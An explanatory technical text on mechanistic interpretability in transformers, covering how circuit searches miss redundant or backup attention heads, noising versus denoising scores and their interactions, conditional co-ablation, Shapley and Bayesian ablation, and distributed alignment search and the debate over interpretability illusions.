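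The order of removal also matters. McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect while preparing to automate repeated ablations, in which a program removes one component, scores the rest again and repeats. Each removal changes what the remaining components do, so later scores measure their effects in an increasingly damaged network. A head that ranks highly after ten removals may have contributed nothing to the answer in the intact model, or even made the answer less likely.

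## Why do circuit searches miss parts that back each other up, and what recovers them?

Most circuit searches corrupt one part at a time in an otherwise intact model. If a backup compensates for the corrupted part, that part scores close to zero and the search discards it. Restoring parts one at a time in a corrupted model finds backups but misses parts that only work together. Running both searches recovers more of the circuit. So does removing a known part and then looking for parts that have become important. Neither approach finds everything, because some parts have a measurable effect only when a researcher changes several at once, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

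### How a search handles a gate

Suppose an output depends on two parts, A and B, and is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A's noising score is how far the output falls when only A takes its corrupted value in the clean run. Its denoising score is how far the output rises when only A takes its clean value in the corrupted run. The interaction between A and B is the noising score minus the denoising score.

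| Output | Denoising score of A | Interaction | Noising score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½A + ½B | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The interaction here also equals the effect of restoring both parts minus the effects of restoring each alone, which for OR is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Earlier sections calculated interactions from ablations, which reverses the sign. Below, "joint-ablation interaction" refers to the ablation version.

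Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the third arrangement an ADDER gate and work out which gates three common types of search can find. A greedy search corrupts edges one at a time and leaves an edge corrupted if the output barely changes. ACDC, the program from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works this way. A gradient method estimates every edge's score at once from how steeply the output responds to small changes. A mask method learns how much of each edge's clean value to keep, with the goal of preserving the output with as few edges as possible.

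Suppose A and B are the inputs to an OR gate, and a greedy noising search tests A first. Corrupting A changes nothing because B is still clean, so the search leaves A corrupted. Corrupting B then breaks the output, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. A gradient method finds neither, because a small change to one input has no effect while the other is fully active. A mask method keeps only one, because a second edge makes the circuit larger without improving the output.

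| Search | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | ADDER inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy or mask, noising | all | one | all |
| Gradient, noising | all | none | all |
| Greedy or mask, denoising | one | all | all |
| Gradient, denoising | none | all | all |

A circuit that includes only one of an OR gate's two inputs, A and B, can still pass the usual test of faithfulness, which is to run the circuit alone and compare its output with the full model's. Either input is enough to reproduce the output, and searches that favour small circuits tend to drop the other. Chen and colleagues therefore also removed each circuit from the model and measured how far performance fell. If the circuit contains A but not B, the model can still use B after the circuit is removed, so performance falls less than it would if both were removed.

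The ACDC paper noted in 2023 that OR gates make circuits incomplete. In 2024 Aaron Mueller described two related problems, which Chen and colleagues discuss. One is preemption, where a backup cause acts only if the first doesn't, as when a father rings the school only if the mother hasn't. The other is that causal dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose A raises neuron B from 3 to 5, and neuron C fires whenever B is above 1. Removing A lowers B to 3, and removing B stops C, but removing A has no effect on C because B is still above 1. A search that chained strong links together would wrongly include A in the explanation for C.

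### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues proposed running every search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They classified an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising found it, and as part of an ADDER if both did. They tested the classification on GPT-2 small, using the name-copying task (IOI) from the previous section. For each component that receives several edges of one type, they removed one or two of those edges at random and measured the change in the model's predictions, repeating this 30 times.

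The effects of removing edges matched their labels. Removing a second AND edge did little further damage, removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Almost all OR edges came from heads that perform the same function in the IOI circuit, while AND edges typically came from heads with different functions. The labeling didn't use the heads' functions, so this is good independent evidence that the OR edges come from interchangeable heads.

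The number of gates of each type is less informative. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits at about the same size, which forces the numbers of AND and OR edges to be about equal. If each search returns 1,000 edges and the two circuits share 700, then 300 edges count as AND and 300 as OR, regardless of the model. An additive edge near the cut-off can also appear in only one circuit and be mislabelled. The researchers used equal sizes to limit such errors, but this can't eliminate them.

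Combining the two searches produced more complete circuits. The comparison covered circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on three tasks, using a greedy method, a gradient method and a mask method. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The gradient method improved most, as expected, because it finds no OR edges by noising.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With the mask method and 5,000 edges on IOI, noising circuits from different random seeds differed from each other by about 510 more edges, on average, than combined circuits did. With the gradient method, which makes no arbitrary choice between the inputs to an OR gate, this gap was only 14.5 edges. This supports the view that circuits differ between runs partly because the search picks at random among interchangeable edges.

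Combined circuits were no more faithful than noising circuits when run alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that combined circuits are better. But including backups does little to raise a circuit's faithfulness score.

Noising and denoising searches can both miss the same parts. Suppose a neuron fires when at least two of its three inputs are active, and all three are active in the clean run. Corrupting any one input leaves two active, so the neuron still fires. Restoring any one input in the corrupted run doesn't make it fire. Each input's noising score, denoising score and interaction are therefore all 0, although the neuron depends entirely on these inputs. A greedy search would find two of them and miss the one it tested first.

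Chen and colleagues claim that any circuit breaks down into AND, OR and ADDER gates. A neuron that activates when at least two of its three inputs are active can be written this way, as (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C). But the neuron computes this in one step, so a researcher can't intervene on the smaller gates separately and has to change two inputs together to see the inputs' effect.

### Why noising and denoising scores disagree

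Real components rarely behave like exact logic gates, but the same problem affects them. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that for any attention head or MLP in a transformer,

noising score = denoising score + I

I = Y(clean) − Y(M restored) − Y(M corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

Here Y is the measured output and M is the component. "M restored" means the corrupted run with M set to its clean value, and "M corrupted" means the clean run with M set to its corrupted value. Suppose Y is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, restoring M alone raises Y to 3, and corrupting M alone lowers it only to 3.5. The denoising score is then 3, the noising score is 0.5, and the interaction is −2.5.

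The identity is simple algebra, but it matters because researchers usually interpret a noising score as the effect that passes through one component, when it also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising score the "pure" effect because it measures M's contribution while everything that bypasses M stays at its corrupted value. That doesn't make it M's true importance, because the denoising score measures M's effect when the rest of the model is processing the corrupted prompt, while the noising score measures it when the rest is processing the clean prompt.

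In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every component. At a given layer and position, it is the sum h + r, where h is what component M writes and r is everything else, including what earlier layers and other heads in the same layer write. Changing the prompt changes both h and r, but patching M changes only h, so later layers receive a mixture of two runs. If those layers were linear, the effects of h and r would add without interacting.

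Later layers aren't linear. For small changes, the interaction is approximately

I ≈ δhᵀHδr

where δh and δr are the differences in h and r between the two runs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, which measures how curved the later computation is. It follows that the size of the interaction is at most K × |δh| × |δr|, where K is the greatest curvature between the two runs.

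For example, suppose later layers turn the total x = h + r into an output x − x²/4. Both h and r are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output is 0.75 with either one alone and 1 with both. The denoising score of h is then 0.75, its noising score is 0.25 and the interaction is −0.5, so h and r behave like a partial OR gate. If both are only ½ in the clean run, the interaction shrinks to −0.125, a quarter of its previous size.

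The two scores should therefore agree best when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. In the first version of their paper, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of small language models by each score and compared the rankings. On subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the rank correlation was 0.99. It was 0.51 on IOI when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, and 0.52 on completing a range of years. The revised version reports correlations as low as 0.15 and 0.10, which means a head's rank by one score barely predicts its rank by the other.

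Choosing similar prompts reduces the disagreement but can leave both rankings incomplete. When the researchers corrupted IOI prompts by swapping the two names, the correlation was 0.92. But both versions of the prompt repeat a name, so the heads that detect the repetition ranked low by either score. Corrupting the prompts with the three unrelated names reveals those heads but produces larger interactions.

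### Why compiled models hide the problem

Researchers often test search methods on transformers made with Tracr, a program that translates hand-written code into transformer weights, because they can check the search's results against the code. In the revised version of their study, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions close to zero in 99 of 129 such models. A search that ignores interactions can therefore do well on this benchmark and still miss much of what happens in a trained model.

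A computation can have interactions even if it is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of linear segments joined at kinks. For example, the rule "A + B, but never more than 1" is piecewise linear, and it is an OR gate when A and B are each 0 or 1. The first version of the paper argued that interactions vanish in Tracr models because their computations are piecewise linear, but interactions vanish only if a patch never takes the model across a kink. That fits the revised result, in which most, but not all, of the compiled models had almost no interaction.

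### Interactions in the name-copying circuit

In the revised results for GPT-2 small, the two scores differ for heads with known functions. The table gives each head's effect on the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, with its rank among the model's 144 heads in brackets.

| Head | Function | Denoising score | Interaction | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | copies the right name | 2.58 (1st) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12th) |
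| 9.6 | copies the right name | 1.09 (2nd) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142nd) |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.48 (4th) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20th) |
| 8.6 | steers attention away from the wrong name | −0.02 (133rd) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1st) |
| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19th) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2nd) |

Head 9.6 is one of the three name movers, but noising ranks it third from last because corrupting it alone slightly increases the right name's lead. Denoising ranks the three name movers as the top three heads, but it puts head 8.6, the most important head by noising, near the bottom. Head 8.6 signals which positions the name movers should not attend to, and that signal can't produce the right name when the rest of the model is processing three unrelated names.

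Name movers mostly have negative interactions, as expected of OR inputs, and heads that depend on others have positive ones, but the sign of the interaction is a poor guide to which heads are backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's ablation effect before and after corrupting all three name movers. Head 10.10 has the most negative interaction of the eight backups, but its effect didn't reliably change. The effect of head 11.2 changed by 0.60, even though its interaction is almost zero. Corrupting head 11.2 increases the right name's lead by 0.36 in the intact model, but reduces it by about 0.24 once the name movers are corrupted.

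These results are compatible because the table measures a head's interaction with everything that bypasses it, taken as a whole. A head may back up the name movers while depending on other heads, and the two effects can cancel out. It may also overlap with heads that aren't name movers.

When a researcher corrupts several parts together, the total effect is the sum of their individual noising scores plus a joint-ablation interaction for every subset of two or more parts. There are 2ᵏ − k − 1 such subsets for k parts, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Testing only single parts and pairs can miss redundancy, because if three parts are interchangeable, corrupting any one or two of them changes nothing, and the whole effect appears only when all three are corrupted.

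In GPT-2 small, the second and third MLPs (layers 1 and 2) partly make up for each other's loss on the year-range task. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer endings above 32. Ablating the second MLP lowered this preference by 0.374, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so their joint-ablation interaction is 0.216. But these MLPs also read from one another, and such a chain produces a negative interaction, as in the single-cell model discussed earlier. The first MLP's interactions with each of the next three were between −0.29 and −0.39. When two MLPs are both linked in a chain and partly redundant, the measured interaction is the net of the two effects, so it could understate the redundancy.

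### Removing the known parts first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* addresses a narrower problem. Its method starts from a set of parts that a researcher already considers important, called the primary set, and looks for parts that compensate when the set is gone. For each remaining head u, it calculates

score(u) = E(u, primary set removed) − E(u, primary set present)

where E is the size of the change in the model's predictions when u is ablated. An irrelevant head has little effect in either condition. A head that is always important has a large effect in both, which cancels. Only a head that becomes more important after the removal gets a high score.

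E is the variance of the changes that the ablation causes in the next-token logits, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. The researcher doesn't need to specify which answer is right. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of ½. If ablating u lowers one token's logit by 0.2 and leaves the other unchanged, E is 0.01. If the same ablation lowers that logit by 1 after the primary set is gone, E is 0.25 and the score is 0.24.

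A short proof explains why the method has to damage the model. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b be the activation of a potential backup, which is also 1. The output depends on

q + (1 − q)b

In the intact model, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup doesn't change the output and the gradient with respect to b is zero. A head with the same activation but no connection to the output also has zero ablation effect and zero gradient, so no score based only on activation, ablation effect and gradient can distinguish it from the backup. When q is 0, the output equals b, and ablating the backup destroys the output.

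The proof applies only to measurements of one head at a time. The mixed second derivative with respect to q and b is −1, so a test for interactions would detect the backup without removing anything. Denoising would also find it, since restoring b in a fully corrupted run restores the output. A researcher might also notice that the backup head is active on the same prompts as the primary set, or attends to the same words.

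The IOI experiment used the three name movers as the primary set and tested whether the score could find the eight documented backups among the remaining 141 heads. It measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Ranking of heads | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
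| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the same gradient score | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions, since the gradient score does almost as well when used in the same way. Rescaling by LayerNorm, which can also produce self-repair, doesn't explain the result, since holding the rescaling fixed raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983.

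Because so few heads are backups, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still put many other heads near the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and six were in the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may still take part in the repair. After the name movers were removed, freezing the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond, reduced the right name's lead by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the documented backups.

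Joint ablation shows how much single ablations miss. In the intact model, the right name led by 2.57. Removing the three name movers reduced the lead by 0.28, and removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30. Removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 total from removing them one at a time. The model still kept about half its lead, so other heads must also have supported the right answer.

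The next test was whether the method could repair an incomplete circuit. Incompleteness here is the difference between how much the lead falls in the full model and how much it falls in the circuit when the name movers are removed. A circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. But a smaller gap doesn't confirm that the right heads were added. Heads chosen only for their ablation effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, though on average only one of the eight was a documented backup.

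Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Twelve tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of primary set, compared the conditional co-ablation score with how much repair each head carried out. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. Another test covered eight other models, using as the primary set the heads that continue a repeated sequence. It removed the primary set together with ten more heads, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage on average, but those chosen by two gradient methods that examine only the intact model did 6.6 and 6.9 times as much. One reason may be that any important head would score well on this test, whether or not it is a backup.

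### Where the primary set comes from

The main limitation of conditional co-ablation is that the researcher must supply the primary set, and the results depend heavily on that choice. In one test, 5,000 random sets of three heads were searched for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. With these as the primary set, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, below chance. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered it to 0.74. Leaving out some of the name movers did no harm, as a single one was enough for 0.94.

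That tolerance may not extend to stricter kinds of redundancy. If three heads are fully interchangeable and the primary set contains only one of them, removing it leaves two that can still replace each other, so both would score zero. The single name mover was probably enough because the backups respond gradually to its signal, as the previous section described.

A noising search might also fail to find the primary set, as it would with head 9.6. Denoising is a better starting point. In the ranking by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the top three heads are the three name movers, and five of the eight backups are among the next eight heads, compared with four in conditional co-ablation's top eight. With the name movers left out, their ranking implies a ROC-AUC of 0.86 for the eight backups, and head 11.2, which tends to copy the wrong name, accounts for nearly all the shortfall.

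The two studies replaced the heads' outputs in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Denoising also requires a suitable corrupted prompt and a known right answer, and it can't show whether a head was already contributing in the intact model or started only after the damage. Still, a researcher could use denoising to propose a primary set of heads, and conditional co-ablation to find what takes over when that set is removed. Neither study tried this on a previously unmapped circuit.

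### Averaging over many ablations

Other methods test each part in many states of the network, so they don't need to choose a primary set. The best known uses Shapley values, which come from work on dividing a group's earnings among its members. Starting from the corrupted run, a researcher restores parts one at a time in random order and measures how much each one raises the output. A part's Shapley value is the average of that increase over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to individual neurons in 2020.

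In an OR gate, whichever input is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Unlike noising, this gives credit to both. In an AND gate, the first input contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each again averages ½. Shapley values therefore show that a part is involved, but not whether the parts are redundant or both required. With two parts, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising scores, and reporting the two scores separately is more informative.

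The same averaging hides the difference between a main part and a dormant backup. If either alone is enough to produce the output, each gets a value of ½, even if only one of them does anything in the intact model. The values always add up to the total effect, so ten interchangeable parts would get 0.1 each and might look unimportant.

Bayesian ablation looks for sets of parts that are enough for the task. It assigns a probability to each mask (a list of which parts to keep and which to ablate) and favours masks that leave performance intact. In a simplified version, every mask starts out equally likely, and the researcher discards those under which the model fails. If either A or B is enough (A OR B), three of the four masks succeed, and two of those three keep A, a share of 2/3. If both are needed (A AND B), only one mask succeeds, and it keeps A. An irrelevant part is kept in half of the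 successful masks.

These shares separate the three cases, which Shapley values and noising scores can't do. The masks also show which parts are interchangeable, because every successful mask that lacks A includes B. But the signal weakens quickly as the number of copies grows. With ten interchangeable parts, each is present in 512 of the 1,023 successful masks, or 50.05 per cent, so it looks almost exactly like an irrelevant part. It would take many random samples to notice that the successful masks exclude only the one without any copies.

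Both approaches also test parts in badly damaged networks. A random mask over 144 attention heads removes about 72 of them, and a task like IOI would probably fail under nearly all such masks. Practical versions must focus on masks that keep most of the important parts, and their results depend on how they find those masks.

### Choosing groups from the weights

Another way to reduce the number of combinations is to decide which heads to ablate together before running the model at all. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared what each component writes to the residual stream with what every later component reads. (This is Richard Wang, who did not work on the IOI study.) The strength of a connection is

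C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix through which one component writes, R is the matrix through which the other reads, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the size of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. It ranges from 0 to 1. If one side's directions are random, C² averages 1/d in a space of d dimensions, or about 0.0013 in GPT-2 small.

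Across seven models, 70 to 89 per cent of pairs of heads were far from this chance level. Some pairs were strongly connected, and others were less connected than random directions would be. Wang used the connections to group heads into communities. One community contained all five induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and two of the three name movers from the IOI circuit. Ablating the whole community removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from its context.

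This result is striking for a method that uses no prompts, and it makes such communities good candidates for joint ablation. But it doesn't show that the heads back each other up, because removing a chain of heads that each depend on the previous one would do just as much damage. Heads can also be backups without communicating, since two heads in the same layer can be interchangeable even though neither can read the other's output. To find backups from weights alone, it might be better to look for heads that read from the same sources and whose outputs are read by the same later components.

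### What the searches cost

The table compares the methods for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. A run is one pass of a set of prompts through the model.

| Method | What it can find | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | AND and ADDER inputs | 144 runs |
| Denoising | OR and ADDER inputs | 144 runs |
| Both | inputs to all three gates, but not "two of three" | 288 runs |
| Conditional co-ablation | backups for a given primary set | 283 runs |
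| Ablating every pair | redundancy between two heads | 10,296 runs |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | each head's average contribution | 14,400 runs |
| Bayesian ablation | sets of heads that are enough for the task | one run per mask, usually many |
| Communities from weights | groups of connected heads to test together | no runs; 15 seconds to build the full map |

Noising and denoising every head takes so little compute that there is rarely a good reason to do only one. Testing every pair of heads is also practical. Conditional co-ablation scored the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B in six minutes on one GPU, using 48 prompts. At that speed, ablating all 523,776 pairs would take about a day, and ablating all 178 million groups of three would take about a year. Testing every larger group is infeasible. An exhaustive search over heads can therefore cover functions with two copies, but functions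 with three or more require some way of guessing which heads belong together.

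## Can a search over subspaces or weights find the relevant computation?

A search can find the relevant computation only in part. It can find a few directions that control a behaviour even if no single neuron or attention head does. But finding them shows only that changing those directions is sufficient to change the output. The model may normally reach its answer another way, and other directions may work just as well. Splitting a network's weights instead of its activations allows a stricter test, but that test doesn't reveal duplicate copies of the computation either.

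Most of the searches below look for a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. For example, two directions span a plane, and ten span a ten-dimensional subspace.

### Swapping a learned subspace

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the best-known of these searches, distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate step in the computation. In one of their tasks, a network receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or neither does. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). A natural hypothesis is that the network first works out whether the first pair matches. DAS tests it as follows:

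1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the activation vector of each at one layer.
2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the space.
3. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network on it.
5. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the errors. The network's own weights stay fixed.

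Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C) and the source is (D, D, E, F). Swapping in the source's value for "the first pair matches" should turn the base's answer from "false" to "true", since both pairs would then match. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

The rotation allows DAS to find variables that share neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold

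h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). If h₁ represented x₁, copying it from the second run into the first would produce "true". But the sum would be only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. Rotating the space by 20 degrees separates x₁ from x₂. Swapping the rotated coordinate for x₁ gives a sum of 1.88, and the network answers "true".

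On the matching task, DAS achieved 100 per cent swap accuracy in the first layer of a trained network, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

Perfect swap accuracy can still be misleading. The researchers also studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with 100 per cent accuracy for the relation between the two words. But a second rotation split that subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. The subspace therefore held the identities of the two words rather than a separate record of their relation. When the researchers tried the same split on the matching network, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, which is good evidence that this network does compute whether the first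 pair matches.

A search over enough directions can also succeed by luck. In untrained networks, DAS couldn't raise swap accuracy above chance when the network was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The researcher must also find a suitable subspace size by trial and error, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns the size along with the rotation.

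### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

A swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They constructed a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

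Patching along a unit direction v adds (v·h_source − v·h_base)v to the base vector. For example, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant neurons. When we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the components along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0).

| What is patched | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
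| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The first and second neurons together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) passes the swap test perfectly, although the patch leaves the third neuron unchanged. The first neuron determines the size of the patch, and the second transmits its effect to the output. Patching both neurons in full doesn't change the output, because the second neuron is zero in both runs. Only the patch along (1, 1, 0) activates the second neuron. It stays at zero when either of the other neurons is removed, so this pathway isn't a backup of the kind described earlier.

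Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-copying (IOI) task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the right name came first or second, and the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes almost nothing to the task. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for the signal in the activations of that MLP's 3,072 neurons, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the next step. For the MLP, this is the part that its output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that the name movers' query weights (which help determine where they attend) map to zero.

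The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead. A figure above 100 per cent means the wrong name took the lead on average.

| What is patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that the next step ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

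In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero, and patching the whole vector slightly increased the lead. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write along this direction, and its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention was 0.78.

A different interpretation is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel. In the toy network, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) cancel this way, changing the output by +4 and −4. Cancellation is plausible, since the previous sections described heads that partly cancel one another. But DAS found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction therefore reflects the MLP's position between two parts that communicate,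 not anything the MLP learned. The researchers also argue that exact cancellation is unlikely in every MLP between two such parts.

### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. They applied it to the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output. Patching with only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

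This result depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to unit length. Wu and colleagues note that the original test did rescale it, and they expected rescaling to make the result worse. In fact, patching along the rescaled direction (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives a hidden vector of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third neuron passes. But the direction (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because a single output depends on only one direction, and removing the part that doesn't affect the output always leaves that direction. Without rescaling, both directions fail, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this toy network, with or without rescaling. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so the test can still be informative there.

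Wu and colleagues argue more generally that activations naturally vary along directions that the next weights ignore, so a good direction can include some of that variation. They also think that DAS failed to find anything in the MLP, since patching changed the model's answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time. By comparison, they report swap accuracies of around 85 per cent in their own study of the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the lead, even if the answer rarely changes.

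Both sides accept that the patch affects the output but disagree about whether this explains how the model works. For the narrower purpose of locating computation, the whole-vector patch is the most persuasive evidence. Giving the MLP all the values it would have on the other input doesn't push the model towards the other answer, so this MLP probably doesn't carry the signal in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because information from earlier components can't bypass it at the same position. Another approach is to discourage activations that the network wouldn't produce by itself, such as the vector (3, 2, 1) in the toy network, where the second neuron is always zero without a patch. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a training loss that keeps swapped vectors closer to natural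 ones.

### Maps that do the computing themselves

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the theory behind it allows any reversible map between activation vectors and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this freedom makes perfect alignment uninformative. The theorem covers networks that solve their task, keep every input distinguishable at every layer, and can still produce every output from each layer. For any algorithm that solves the same task, some map gives perfect swap accuracy, provided the network's layers and neurons can accommodate the algorithm's steps.

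A powerful enough map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can identify the whole input from the activation vector and calculate whatever variable the hypothesis specifies. After the swap, it can produce an activation vector that leads to the predicted output.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues found similar results in untrained networks. On the matching task, their most complex maps exceeded 80 per cent swap accuracy. On the IOI task, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent in untrained language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. Linear maps' accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely.

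The nonlinear maps failed when tested on names that hadn't appeared in training, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that generalisation should count heavily in such studies. Restricting the search to linear maps also reduces the risk of finding a variable that the model doesn't store, but it assumes that the model stores the variable linearly and may miss one stored in another form.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) takes several precautions. It uses a linear alignment map and compares the learned subspace with random subspaces and with a simpler splice that doesn't rely on the proposed mechanism. Only the improvement over that simpler splice counts as evidence.

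A real, linear subspace that controls the output may not represent what the researcher thinks it does. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, used DAS on three language models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found a subspace that could turn wrong judgements into right ones, even though the subspace did not seem to represent arithmetic truth. On new examples, a probe could read the model's own prediction from the subspace perfectly but could read the truth no better than chance.

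If a model is about to answer "false" and an experimenter copies in the internal state behind "true", the answer changes to "true" whether or not the sum is correct. When the model judges every training example correctly, its prediction always matches the truth, so no swap can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires examples that the model gets wrong. Prompting the models to reason step by step corrected their answers by bypassing the subspace, so the subspace wasn't necessary for a right answer either.

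### One sufficient subspace among several

DAS returns one subspace, even if several would work. *Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis* (2025) reports that, in small networks trained on synthetic data, several mutually orthogonal projections of the activation vector can each produce the same behaviour. An experimenter who stopped after finding one might assume that it is necessary when it is only sufficient.

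Suppose two neurons have activations h₁ and h₂ that both equal a label y, which is +1 or −1, and the network answers according to the sign of h₁ + h₂. Either neuron alone is enough to give the right answer, so neither is necessary. But swapping one neuron's activation between inputs with opposite labels makes the sum zero, so a search based on swaps, such as DAS, would reject each neuron on its own. It would accept the direction (1, 1), which changes both copies together. DAS can therefore control a behaviour even when a vector contains duplicates, but success along (1, 1) doesn't show whether the network needs both neurons or only one.

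A researcher could remove the subspace that DAS finds and search again in what remains. But the number of successful rounds wouldn't necessarily equal the number of copies, for the same reason that it doesn't in iterative linear erasure.

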